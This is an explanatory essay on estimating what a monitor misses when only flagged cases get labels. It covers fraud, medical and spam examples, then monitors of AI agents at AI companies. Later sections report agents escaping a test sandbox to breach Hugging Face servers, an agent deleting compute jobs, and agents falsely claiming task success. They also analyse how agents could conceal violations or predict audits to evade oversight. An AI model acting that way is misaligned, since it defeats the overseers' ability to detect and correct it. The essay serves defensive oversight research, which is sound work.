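The same problem has other names in other fields, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) traces two of them. In machine learning, Lakkaraju and co-authors formalized the selective labels problem in 2017, in which an earlier decision determines which cases get a label, so the labelled cases are not a random sample. In medicine, Begg and Greenes described verification bias in 1983. When doctors choose which patients get the definitive test partly by the result of a cheaper test, estimates of the cheaper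 test's accuracy can be badly off. Apple tasting is the version in which the learner's own prediction determines which labels appear.

### Precision without recall

Suppose a monitor has handled 1,001,000 payments and flagged 1,000 of them.

| | Violation | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | ? | ? | 1,000,000 |

The top row shows that the monitor's precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 90%. Its recall, the share of all violations it caught, also depends on the bottom left cell.

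If the monitor missed 100 violations, it caught 900 out of 1,000, and its recall is 90%. If it missed 8,100, it caught 900 out of 9,000, and its recall is 10%. The flagged payments and their labels are the same in both worlds, so no analysis of the flagged payments can distinguish them. (The monitor that misses every payment from account a, and has nothing but stars in its record, is the extreme case.)

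As in the four-round example at the start, the labelled payments never include a miss, so recall calculated from them alone is always 100%. A common fairness test, which compares two groups by the share of qualified applicants that a lender accepts, has the same problem. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out that if the lender includes only applicants it accepted, the gap between the groups is always zero, however unfairly it treats the rest.

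### When inspected cases differ from the rest

The missing labels matter more when the inspected cases differ from the others, as in a medical example from Schubert and colleagues. They trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs) from patients who had undergone cardiac catheterization, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. The models predicted which of these patients would then need a stent or bypass surgery.

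The researchers measured how often a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5. Among catheterized patients, the models scored between 0.740 and 0.770. Untested patients have no label for this outcome, so they used serious cardiac events within 30 days as a substitute. On these patients, the models scored between 0.381 and 0.478, worse than guessing.

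The change of outcome could explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it. Other models, trained on forms of the disease that are visible on an ECG, scored between 0.680 and 0.709 on the same untested patients and substitute outcome.

Schubert and colleagues attribute the reversal to doctors' reasons for testing. A doctor who sees a normal ECG orders an invasive test only if something else, such as the patient's symptoms, is worrying. Suppose 5% of patients with a normal ECG have a disease that the ECG doesn't show, and doctors test 80% of those who have the disease but only 4% of those who don't. About 51% of the tested patients with a normal ECG then have the disease, compared with about 1% of the untested ones. A model trained on the tested patients can therefore learn that a normal ECG is a danger sign.

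A fraud monitor could go wrong in the same way if some inspections start with a customer's complaint. If the company inspects payments with low risk scores only when a customer has complained, many of those it inspects will be fraudulent. If the training data don't record the complaints, low-scoring payments will look riskier than they are.

### Retraining can make a miss permanent

Retraining on new labels doesn't necessarily correct such errors. Suppose a monitor flags a certain kind of payment as long as it estimates that at least 10% of those payments are fraudulent. The true share is 12%, and the monitor starts with 100 labels. If nine or fewer of the 100 are frauds, which has about a 23% chance of happening, the estimate is below 10%. The monitor then stops flagging this kind of payment and receives no more labels for it, so its estimate stays the same every time it retrains.

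If the first estimate is too high instead, the monitor keeps flagging, and the new labels bring the estimate down towards 12%. This tends to correct errors in favour of flagging, but errors against flagging last because the monitor gets no labels for the cases it doesn't flag.

*Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) proves a general result of this type. In its example, one kind of case makes up a tenth of the total and shares no features with the others. Flagging it is the right decision, but only by a small margin. A learner that always follows its best estimate has a constant probability of never flagging this kind of case again after its initial random sample, so its expected loss grows in proportion to the number of cases.

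One remedy is to add a margin for uncertainty to each estimate and flag the case if the total exceeds the cutoff. The margin is wide for kinds of cases with few labels, so the monitor keeps flagging them until it has enough labels to justify stopping. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this method needs about 1/ε² cases to bring the average loss down to ε. The guarantee for a learner that labels one initial batch and never updates requires about 1/ε³. For ε = 1%, that is 10,000 cases compared with a million.

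### Spam filters that worked without exploring

Experiments with spam filters suggest that never auditing unflagged cases is sometimes less dangerous than the theory implies. Sculley, in *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007), compared the apple-tasting conversion of Helmbold and colleagues with simpler methods. The conversion collected more labels than it needed, and some learners that did not deliberately explore could do significantly better.

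These were margin-based learners. The classical Perceptron, an early learning algorithm, adjusts only after a mistake. Under one-sided feedback, the only mistakes it can learn from are false alarms, so every adjustment makes it less likely to flag similar cases. A margin-based learner also adjusts after a correct prediction that was close to the decision boundary. When that prediction was a flag, the adjustment makes it more likely to flag similar cases.

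Sculley (2007), in *Online Active Learning Methods for Fast Label-Efficient Spam Filtering*, tested label-efficient filters, which could request the label of any message. The filters worked through two public collections of 92,189 and 37,822 messages in a fixed order. Sculley tested three types of filter with four rules for requesting labels, where s is the message's distance from the boundary between spam and legitimate mail:

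| Rule | Probability of requesting the label |
|---|---|
| Uniform | the same for every message |
| b-sampling | b/(b + s) |
| Logistic margin | e^(−γs) |
| Fixed margin | 1 if s is below a cutoff, otherwise 0 |

The three rules that favour uncertain messages matched the accuracy of uniform sampling with as little as a tenth of the labels. In one comparison on the larger collection, each rule requested about 3,000 labels, or 3.2% of the messages. By the end, the logistic and fixed-margin rules were requesting labels for less than 1% of messages.

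The fixed-margin rule never checks a confident prediction, so a filter that starts out confidently wrong can stay that way, as Sculley points out. That didn't happen in the tests. The filters learned in small steps and tended to make low-confidence mistakes before any high-confidence ones.

This is good evidence that learning without exploration can work on ordinary email. But Sculley could verify it only because both collections came with a label for every message. A company with a live monitor can't check this way whether its monitor resembles these filters or the monitor that stopped flagging a kind of payment.

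### A loss that rewards the wrong model

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which retraining goes as wrong as it can. Performative prediction is the study of models that change the population they make predictions about, as when a lender's decisions affect people's credit scores. In this example, selective labels alone cause the failure, without any such change in the population.

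Suppose every case is a violation. Each case has one feature, x, which is −1 for 90% of cases and 1 for the other 10%. The model has one weight, θ, between 0 and some maximum B, and gives each case the score θx. It flags cases with a score of at least 0 and estimates the probability of a violation as 1/(1 + e^(−θx)). Retraining chooses the weight that minimizes the logarithmic loss.

With labels for all cases, the average loss is

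$$0.9\ln(1+e^{\theta})+0.1\ln(1+e^{-\theta}),$$

which is smallest at θ = 0. Every case then has a score of 0, so the monitor flags everything, and it is right to do so. With any positive weight, the monitor flags only the cases with x = 1. On these, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−θ)), which keeps falling as θ grows, so retraining moves the weight all the way to B. (The flagging threshold stays at 0 throughout.)

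If B is 5, the loss on the flagged cases falls to 0.007, while the loss on all cases rises from 0.69 at θ = 0 to 4.5. The monitor has perfect precision but misses 90% of the violations. It estimates a probability of 0.7% for cases that are certain to be violations, and every round of retraining produces the same weight and so the same estimate.

### Bounds without audits

If we assume nothing about the unflagged cases, any number of them could be violations. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, start by allowing every possible set of missing labels and asking which conclusions hold for all of them. The monitor with 900 correct flags could have missed anywhere from 0 to 1,000,000 violations, so its recall lies between 0.09% and 100%.

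Even bounds this wide can settle some comparisons. To test whether another decision rule is better than the current one, Liu and colleagues assume that the current rule was right about every case with a missing label. This is the assumption most favourable to the current rule, so if the other rule still makes fewer mistakes, it does so whatever the true labels are.

For a monitor that never inspects unflagged cases, this means treating them all as harmless. Suppose only 20 of the 100 flagged payments in some group are frauds. If the monitor stopped flagging this group, it would avoid 80 false alarms and add 20 misses, so it would make 60 fewer mistakes. No similar argument can justify flagging more, because the additional cases might all be harmless. So without audits or assumptions, the monitor can learn from its data that it flags too much, but not that it flags too little.

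### Estimates that depend on assumptions

To get an estimate instead of a bound, we have to assume something about how cases came to be inspected. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, set out the standard conditions for estimating a model's average loss from selective labels. Two of them concern the selection of cases:

- Among cases with the same recorded features, those with labels are no more and no less likely to be violations than those without.
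- Every kind of case has some minimum probability of getting a label.

Under these conditions, importance weighting works as it does in EXP4.AT, with each labelled case weighted by one over its probability of getting a label. (Ulichney and Coston need two further conditions because they also want to predict a model's performance in a different population, such as another hospital's patients.)

The first condition can't be tested with the available data. It fails in the ECG example because the doctors used information that the models didn't have. In a simulation of that example, Schubert and colleagues found that weights based on the ECG signal alone didn't prevent the reversal, but weights based on everything that influenced testing did.

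A monitor with a fixed threshold fails the second condition. It never inspects payments below the threshold, so their probability of inspection is zero and no weight exists for them.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) reports that Lakkaraju and co-authors used differences between decision-makers to evaluate predictions without filling in all the missing outcomes. Suppose a company randomly assigns payments to two teams, one of which flags 1% and the other 5%. The second team's flagged cases provide information about the kinds of payments that the first team lets through, but not about payments that neither team would flag.

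We can also assume that similar cases have similar risks. If 40% of payments just above the flagging threshold are fraudulent, and we assume that this share changes by at most 15 percentage points per unit of score, then the share one unit below the threshold must be between 25% and 55%. Valdrighi and colleagues retrain a model against the worst labels that such limits allow. In a simulated lending market with 100,000 applicants per round and 400 rounds of retraining, their method came closer than the other methods tested to the model that a lender with all the labels would choose.

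In the main experiments, the lender already knew how fast the risk could change. A lender with a fixed threshold can't learn this from accepted applicants alone, so in another experiment Valdrighi and colleagues estimated it from a small group of applicants accepted at random.

### What a random audit can find

Both conditions on selection hold by design if the company audits unflagged cases at random. It chooses the audit probabilities itself, so no hidden information can influence which cases get labels, and it can keep every probability above zero.

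Let aᵢ be the probability of auditing unflagged case i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the case is a violation and 0 if it's harmless. The estimated number of missed violations is

$$\hat M=\sum_{i\ \text{audited}}\frac{y_i}{a_i}.$$

The weights make the estimate right on average, as they do for the estimated losses in EXP4.AT. If we audit 3% of unflagged cases and find four violations, the estimate M̂ is 4/0.03, or about 133 misses. To estimate recall, we divide the number of violations the monitor caught by that number plus M̂.

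An estimate that is right on average is of little use if violations are rare and the audit is small. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000,000 unflagged payments are violations, and 1,000 payments are audited. Each violation found adds 1,000 to the estimate, so the estimate can never be close to 100. About 90% of the time the audit finds none and the estimate is zero, and about 9% of the time it finds one and the estimate is 1,000.

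A clean audit of 1,000 unflagged payments limits how many violations the monitor could have missed. If it had missed 3,000, or 0.3% of the unflagged payments, the audit would have had only a 5% chance of finding none. So with 95% confidence, a clean audit rules out only miss rates above about 0.3%. The monitor caught 900 violations, so its recall could still be as low as 23%.

For larger audits, the numbers are:

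| Payments audited | Chance of finding none of the 100 | Typical error of the estimate | Misses still possible after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 316 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 99 | 300 |
| 30,000 | 5% | 57 | 100 |
| 200,000 | practically zero | 20 | 13 |

(The typical error is the standard deviation of the estimate when there are 100 misses. The last column uses 95% confidence.)

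The company would have to audit about 30,000 unflagged payments to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the 100 violations. To estimate the number of violations to within about 20%, it would have to audit a fifth of all unflagged payments.

Small audits are much better at detecting large failures. If the monitor had missed 8,100 violations, as in the second of the two worlds above, an audit of 1,000 payments would be expected to find about eight, and the chance of finding none would be about 0.03%. That audit is therefore enough to distinguish the two worlds, which was impossible using a million payments without audits.

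The random inspections in the apple-tasting algorithms can serve as an audit, since the monitor knows their probability. But the rate that keeps total mistakes low may be far too small to measure recall. In the accounts example with a million payments, that rate is 0.1%, so the sample has about 1,000 payments and usually contains none of the 100 violations.

An audit of 30,000 payments catches only three of the 100 violations on average, and nearly all its inspections count as false alarms in the basic model. The violations caught rarely justify an audit of this size. A company would run one because it needs to know the miss rate, or because a single find would reveal a whole kind of fraud.

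### Auditing risky cases more often

The company can manage with fewer audits if it audits suspicious cases at a higher rate. Suppose the 50,000 unflagged payments with the highest risk scores contain 80 of the 100 violations, and the other 950,000 contain 20. With 30,000 audits available, the company audits 10,000 of the high-scoring payments (20%) and 20,000 of the rest (about 2.1%).

It now finds about 16 violations on average instead of three. Each find among the high scores counts as 5, and each find among the rest counts as 47.5. To calculate the typical error, we add up (1 − aᵢ)/aᵢ over the missed violations and take the square root, assuming that the company draws each case independently:

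$$\sqrt{80\cdot 4+20\cdot 46.5}\approx 35.$$

With uniform sampling, the company would need about 74,000 audits to reach the same accuracy.

If the company ignored the weights and applied the overall rate of about 16 finds in 30,000 audits to all the unflagged payments, it would estimate about 550 misses instead of 100.

The method also depends on the risk score, which may come from the same monitor that missed the violations. Suppose the score is so misleading that the high-scoring group contains only 20 of the violations and the other group contains 80. The estimate from the audit above is still right on average, with a typical error of about 62, compared with 57 for uniform sampling. So a bad score does little harm as long as the company audits a reasonable share of the payments that look safe.

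But suppose it had trusted the score more and spent 29,000 audits on the high-scoring payments and 1,000 on the rest. It would then have a 92% chance of finding none of the 80 violations with low scores. If it finds none, it estimates about 20 misses in total, a fifth of the true number. The estimate still looks precise, because the usual formula uses only the violations it found and gives a margin of error of about 4. In the other 8% of cases, each low-scoring violation it finds adds 950 to the estimate. Inverse weights produce this kind of high variance when audit probabilities are close to zero.

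If the audit never samples low-scoring cases, as under Sculley's fixed-margin rule, its estimate of the number of misses is wrong even on average, because it counts only misses among the risky cases. One safeguard is to reserve part of the budget for a uniform sample of all unflagged cases, large enough to detect the miss rate the company cares about.

### Mistakes in the audit itself

When violations are rare, the estimate is also sensitive to reviewers mistaking harmless cases for violations. If reviewers wrongly call 0.1% of harmless payments fraudulent, a uniform audit of 30,000 payments produces about 30 false finds and three real ones, which raises the estimate from 100 misses to about 1,100. The company can correct most of this error by having someone else review the 33 finds. Finding violations that the reviewers overlooked takes much more work, because someone has to review the other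 29,967 payments again.

Follow-up inspections can also distort the count. Suppose a 3% audit finds a fraud, and the company then inspects 40 other payments from the same account and finds them all fraudulent. If it gives these payments the audit's weight of 33, it inflates the estimate by more than 1,300 misses. The estimate should include only the randomly drawn payments, since their weights already account for the payments that weren't drawn.

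## How far the bounds apply to monitors of AI agents

Companies that develop AI models also use them internally as agents, which carry out long tasks such as writing and running code. Other AI models serve as monitors, which read the agents' transcripts and flag suspicious ones. Each transcript is a case, and a harmful or unauthorized action in it is a violation. People read only a tiny share of the transcripts, so companies can't count the violations their monitors missed.

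### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI published figures for a monitor of this kind. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), the monitor covers about 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic. A strong reasoning model finishes reviewing the transcripts about 30 minutes after the event.

IT Brief UK reported that the monitor processed tens of millions of transcripts in its first five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many because OpenAI staff were testing the system. None triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) calculate from OpenAI's figures that between 0.001% and 0.01% of the transcripts were escalated for review.

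In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity test left their isolated environment and broke into servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The news site Diario TI reports that OpenAI wasn't running its misbehaviour monitors on such tests. By November, OpenAI had extended its monitoring to all internal deployments that use tools, according to its report *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

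The newer system starts with a cheap screen that looks for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. An AI reviewer then reads whatever the screen flags. The reviewer also gets a random 5% of the activity that the screen passes, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains. OpenAI takes this sample because it is still finding out whether the screen detects unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. (Internal coding traffic skips the screen, so the AI reviewer reads all of it.)

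The 5% sample works like random inspection in the apple-tasting algorithms. If the screen never flags a certain kind of violation, an average of 19 such violations get through before one reaches the reviewer. If the reviewer recognizes only one in five of them, the effective inspection rate is 1%, and an average of 99 get through before the reviewer recognizes one.

By the earlier formula, a rate of 5% is best for ten million cases and one unknown kind of violation if a miss is 25,000 times as bad as a needless inspection. That ratio seems reasonable when an AI model does the inspecting and a missed violation could be a break-in. It would be hard to justify if a person had to read every sampled transcript.

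### Flags without labels

In apple tasting, every flag produces a true label. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and that people review about 50 of them. Automatic filters select which flags people see. The theory can be applied to this arrangement in two ways, depending on whose judgement we treat as the label.

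If only a person's judgement counts as a label, then flagging a case means sending it to a person, and all the AI models together form the monitor. This monitor flags about 50 of at least 50 million transcripts a week. Choosing all 50 at random would give each violation at most a one-in-a-million chance of inspection, which is too low for random inspection to be useful. The company therefore has to review the most suspicious transcripts, and it gets no human labels for the rest.

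If we accept the AI reviewer's verdicts as labels, labels are plentiful and reviewing a 5% sample is practical. But an AI reviewer that misjudges one kind of transcript will probably keep misjudging similar ones. As with human reviewers who clear every fraudulent refund, the regret bound then guarantees only that the monitor will learn to match the reviewer's verdicts.

Flagging more cases doesn't help if nobody has time to review them. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) finds that when AI flags need human review and reviewers are scarce, the false-alarm rate matters as much as the amount of detection. If 1,000 of the 100,000 weekly flags were real violations and people reviewed 50 random flags a week, they would find one violation every two weeks on average. The filters have to do much better than random selection, so their misses matter as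 much as the monitor's.

### How companies look for missed violations

OpenAI compared its monitor with reports from employees and found that it had flagged every interaction they reported separately, as well as other incidents. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a research summary from the AI policy institute GovAI, argues that this is weak evidence of the monitor's performance if employees catch only the obvious cases.

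Suppose agents commit 1,000 violations, of which 100 are obvious. The monitor flags all the obvious ones and 180 of the others, while employees report only obvious ones. The monitor has then flagged every violation that employees report, but its recall is only 28%. The number of reports also matters. If there are only ten, a monitor that misses a quarter of the cases employees notice still has about a 6% chance of flagging all ten.

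OpenAI and Anthropic also test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kinds of harmful action a misaligned model might take. The company knows each transcript's label, so it can count the misses directly. This avoids the problem of hidden labels, but it measures recall only for attacks that somebody thought of. GovAI therefore recommends making synthetic attacks as similar as possible to real ones.

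GovAI also points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often these transcripts get through the later filters to a person. It recommends that companies publish the share of outputs they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. Multiplying the three gives a rough estimate of recall for the whole process:

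$$\text{recall}\approx\text{coverage}\times\text{share sent to review}\times\text{share escalated}.$$

If coverage is 99.9%, half the covered attacks reach a person, and reviewers escalate 80% of those, recall is about 40%. With coverage of 0.2%, recall would be 0.08%, and better filters could not raise it above 0.2%. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that the company's monitoring coverage of internal traffic ranges from 100% for some agent transcripts to 0.02% for miscellaneous traffic. It adds that the cyber incidents behind the company's higher risk rating all happened in traffic monitored at 0.2%.

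### What AI reviewers miss

Measuring an AI reviewer's misses on real transcripts requires someone to label the cases it passed. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, did this for a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. People read all the transcripts in several batches of test conversations and compared their findings with the results of the agent's automatic quality check. In one batch, the check caught two of nine recurring problems. In another, it passed all 100 conversations, but people confirmed 23 defects in them.

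These samples are small and come from a single product. The 95% confidence interval is 6% to 55% for the first result and 0% to 14% for the second. But the researchers also found out why the check missed so much, and the main reason wasn't that the AI judge failed to notice.

The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described a problem with order confirmation or the shopping cart. The scoring form had only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalization), and the judge filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". The pass/fail check ignored these scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a hard-coded condition, so none of the 125 notes had any effect. A test of the judge alone would have missed this fault, which is a good reason to run synthetic attacks through the whole process, as GovAI recommends.

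The missing categories also limit what a regret bound could guarantee. Half of the 30 recurring problems that people confirmed were in categories missing from the form. If every rule in H relies on the three scores, even the best rule may miss most of the problems in those categories, and a monitor with zero regret would then miss them too.

A company that knows its check's recall can sometimes correct its count of problems. If a check with a recall of 22% and no false alarms finds two problems, the estimated total is 2/0.22, or about nine. But if the check finds nothing, dividing by the recall still gives zero. Zhang and colleagues point out that the standard correction for imperfect tests therefore can't recover the true defect rate from a check that reports no defects.

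*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured misses on a much larger scale. It studied false success, in which an agent claims to have completed a task, such as issuing a refund, when it hasn't. Of 9,876 transcripts from a customer-service benchmark, 1,730 were failures, and the agent claimed success in 616 of those.

Advani asked five AI models to judge whether the agent had completed its task, using several prompts. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, no combination of model and prompt scored above 0.65. A simple statistical detector based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. On a second benchmark, where agents call apps and a database records the outcome, a similar detector scored 0.95 and the best judge scored 0.54. For the same number of flags, the detectors found four to eight times as many false successes as the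 best judge.

The judges relied heavily on the agent's own words, and gave a transcript a clearly higher completion score when the agent sounded confident, whether or not the task was done. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better. But a company that used such judges to supply labels would have received labels with the consistent kind of error.

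The detectors could also learn from labels that a live monitor lacks. Both benchmarks check the outcome of every task, so even the transcripts a monitor would have let through are labeled. To train a similar detector on its own traffic, a company would need an independent record of outcomes or labels for a random sample of unflagged cases.

### Audits at Pinterest

Pinterest has people audit a sample of the items passed by its system for triaging images and text for quality. The system, described in *PINSIEVE* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), doesn't monitor AI agents, but it has the same feedback problem. An AI model scores items that simpler models couldn't settle. Items that score at or above a threshold go to human reviewers, and the rest pass automatically.

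PinSieve records whether each label came from an escalation or an audit, and how likely the audit was. To estimate the miss rate, the company weights audited cases by the inverse of their audit probabilities, as in the random audits of the previous section.

Gao and colleagues also cap extreme weights, which makes the estimate more stable but can make it too low. For example, if an audit of 2% of the passed items finds three violations, each should have a weight of 50, for an estimate of 150 misses. A cap of 20 lowers that estimate to 60.

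The new model raised the share of items that pass automatically from 20% to 42%, while the estimated miss rate fell slightly. Without the audits, Pinterest couldn't have known whether the additional items contained more violations.

The researchers also studied how to retrain the model without reinforcing its blind spots. They compared training on a representative random sample with training on a mixture that added uncertain and recent cases. The mixture had to stay close to the natural share of violations and the usual distribution of scores. In a test on six months of stored data, the mixture reduced the average miss rate from 17.7% to 13.3% when the lower-scoring half of the items passed automatically.

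A company could use the same design for AI agents, but it would work only for fairly common violations. OpenAI's monitor raised no alert of the highest severity in tens of millions of transcripts. If one transcript in ten million contained a violation that serious, a random audit would have to cover about 30 million transcripts to have a 95% chance of including one.

### New models and old rules

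The mistake bounds assume that the true rule and the class H stay the same. But companies often replace their agents' models. In an analysis described by Help Net Security, researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI note that a new model behaves differently as soon as it goes live, while the monitor keeps applying its old criteria until someone updates them.

By the earlier bound, random inspection makes at most about 2√(kT) mistakes on T cases with k kinds of violation. Suppose an agent handles a million cases a month and each month's new model brings one new kind of violation. After m months there have been m kinds and m million cases, so the bound is about 2,000m mistakes, an average of 2,000 a month however long the monitor runs. If the number of kinds stayed fixed, the monthly average would shrink towards zero.

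Companies can also make this worse by dropping rules that have never found anything, another habit the same analysis mentions. A monitor is right to discard any rule that raises a false alarm when some rule is perfect, but if the agents change, a discarded rule may be the only one that would have caught a new kind of violation.

Measurements of a monitor's recall also go out of date. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which considers letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies, warns that findings about internal monitoring may not hold for long because the monitoring changes continuously.

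### Late and unreliable labels

The theory also assumes that a correct label arrives before the next case. But human reviewers of agent-written code usually read the agent's explanation of what it did. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers argue that this makes reviewers more likely to accept the agent's account. The reviewers' errors would then be consistent rather than random.

Late labels weaken the bounds less. The following estimate directly extends the proof for random inspection. If a label takes d cases to arrive, the monitor can miss up to d more violations of a new kind after inspecting one, before it learns from the label. The ceiling on expected misses therefore rises from M−(1/p − 1) to M−(1/p − 1 + d). If a company processes 30 million transcripts in five months, about 4,000 arrive in half an hour. A 30-minute delay adds at most about 4,000 misses for each unknown kind of violation,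 and far fewer if violations are rare.

Some delays are much longer. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search of old transcripts that flagged 9.2 million for closer review. Anthropic did not find an incident from January until August, so its monitor could learn nothing from that violation for seven months.

However, this search also shows that a missed violation can be found later, because the company had kept the transcripts and could inspect them again with better tools. People discover other misses through the damage they cause. The commentary on Anthropic's risk report describes one such case, in which an unmonitored agent deleted a large number of computing jobs. The apple-tasting model is therefore too pessimistic for violations with visible consequences, which can be discovered without a flag, but it describes quiet ones well.

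### When a single miss is intolerable

In the accounts example with 10,000 payments, random inspection allows 199 expected mistakes, of which up to 99 may be misses. That is a good result if each miss costs a few euros, but not if a single miss could let an agent sabotage the training of its successor.

Random inspection helps a monitor recognize repeats of a violation it has already caught, but this is no use if the first violation does irreparable harm. A monitor that randomly inspects 5% of the cases it classifies as harmless has a 95% chance of missing any particular violation among them. It would have to inspect 99% of them to reduce that chance to 1%.

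A monitor could instead flag every doubtful case, and it would then miss nothing if some rule is perfect and every label is correct. With the 1,023-level risk score, it would raise at most 1,023 false alarms, which a team reviewing 50 cases a week could handle in about 20 weeks. With Littlestone's class of rules for 20 yes/no attributes, the maximum is 1,048,575 false alarms, and the same team would need about 400 years.

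Thorough inspections can also be expensive. METR, an evaluation organization, and Redwood Research reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries when they examined the Hugging Face incident. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that the on-site work took six days instead of the planned two, and that the AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000.

The no-miss guarantee would also require the company to hold every doubtful action until the reviewer answered, but the monitors described here mostly read transcripts after the agent has acted. The basic model assigns a loss of 0 to a caught violation, but catching an agent after it has deleted files doesn't restore them.

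Late detection can still prevent harm if the damage takes time. OpenAI ran its new monitors on the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident. Diario TI reports that the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before the point at which the agents had breached Hugging Face's systems. In a real case in September, the monitors detected a model reaching the internet within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. When a violation takes time to cause damage, the time between the violation and the response is more informative than the number of mistakes. GovAI recommends that companies publish this response time.

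### Agents that respond to the chance of an audit

The mistake bounds hold even against an adversary that reacts to the monitor's earlier decisions, provided it can't predict the monitor's random draws. But they don't show whether inspection discourages violations. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) studies an agent that knows how likely an audit is and chooses its behaviour accordingly.

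The agent can take an authorized or an unauthorized action. If it takes the unauthorized one, it also chooses how much effort to put into concealing it. The company that provides the agent commits to choosing audits at random and sets the sanction, which for an AI agent is a penalty in its training objective.

The basic condition comes from the economics of crime. An agent is deterred if the expected sanction is at least as large as its gain. To include concealment, let g be the gain from the violation, S the sanction and p the probability of an audit. Concealment effort e costs the agent k(e), and an audit then detects the violation with probability d(e). Violating doesn't pay, whatever the effort, if

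$$p\;\ge\;\frac1S\,\max_e\frac{g-k(e)}{d(e)} .$$

Suppose the gain from a violation is 10 and the sanction is 1,000. If the agent can't conceal the violation and audits always detect it, an audit probability of 1% is enough to deter it. If the agent can spend 4 on concealment to reduce the chance of detection to 10%, the audit probability times the sanction must be at least (10 − 4)/0.1 = 60. The company then has to audit at least 6% of cases, or raise the sanction to 6,000 and keep auditing 1%.

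If spending 4 removes all the evidence, d(e) is zero and no audit probability or sanction is large enough to deter the violation. The company then has to preserve better evidence, make concealment more costly or reduce the gain from the violation. It can reduce the gain by rewarding the agent for stopping when it can't complete a task legitimately. If stopping earns 7, the violation gains the agent only 3 more, which is less than the 4 it spends on concealment.

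Gans and Holden conclude that rare random audits can deter every type of agent under three conditions:

- Evidence of the violation survives attempts to conceal it.
- The agent can't find out before it acts whether there will be an audit.
- The company can make the sanction as large as necessary, instead of only withholding the reward for the task.

The third condition matters most when a task has no legitimate solution. If an agent earns nothing by stopping and loses only its reward if caught cheating, then trying to cheat can never leave it worse off than stopping, provided the attempt has no other downside. Gans and Holden find this problem in the Hugging Face incident. No OpenAI model had ever solved most of the tasks that the agents discussed, and the agents expected nothing worse than disqualification. The second condition failed too, because OpenAI had fixed the grading method in advance,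 which made it worth learning about. However, the evidence of the main violation survived.

To see why the second condition is so important, suppose the agent can pay a cost c to find out whether there will be an audit, and violates only if there won't be one. Its expected gain is (1 − p)g − c, so deterrence requires p ≥ 1 − c/g. With a gain of 10 and a cost of 1, the company has to audit at least 90% of cases. The sanction doesn't appear in the formula because the agent never risks it. Rare audits with severe sanctions are therefore the most vulnerable to an agent that can find out whether it will be audited.

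If audits don't deter an agent, it may respond by concealing more. Gans and Holden show that the chance of catching such an agent can fall as audits become more frequent. This complicates the audit estimates from the previous section, which correct for uninspected cases but not for violations that inspectors failed to recognize. If a company doubles its audits and the estimated number of misses falls, the agents may be committing fewer violations or hiding them better.

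When audits target people or firms, the sanction usually has a limit, and some would lose more than others if caught. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) analyses a uniform audit rate in this situation. If a violation gains everyone 10, a rate of 2% deters only those who would lose at least 500 if caught. If these losses are spread evenly between 100 and 1,000, a rate of 5% deters 89% of people, and deterring the rest takes a rate of 10%. The paper shows that deterring everyone is optimal only in the limit where audits cost nothing.

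Gans and Holden's result depends on the agent responding to the sanction as it does in their model. They acknowledge that a sanction written into the training objective may not change how the agent ranks its actions. If it doesn't, raising the sanction has no effect, and the company has to rely on detection.

If agents do respond, the inspection rate that minimizes mistakes may be too low to deter them. For one unknown kind of violation, the apple-tasting rate over T cases is 1/√T, which is 1% for 10,000 cases and 0.1% for a million. The rate needed to deter them doesn't depend on the number of cases. If a violation gains the agent 10, the sanction is 1,000 and there is no concealment, that rate is 1%. A monitor using the apple-tasting rate would therefore deter the agent over 10,000 cases, but over a million cases the expected sanction would be 1, a tenth of the gain from each violation.
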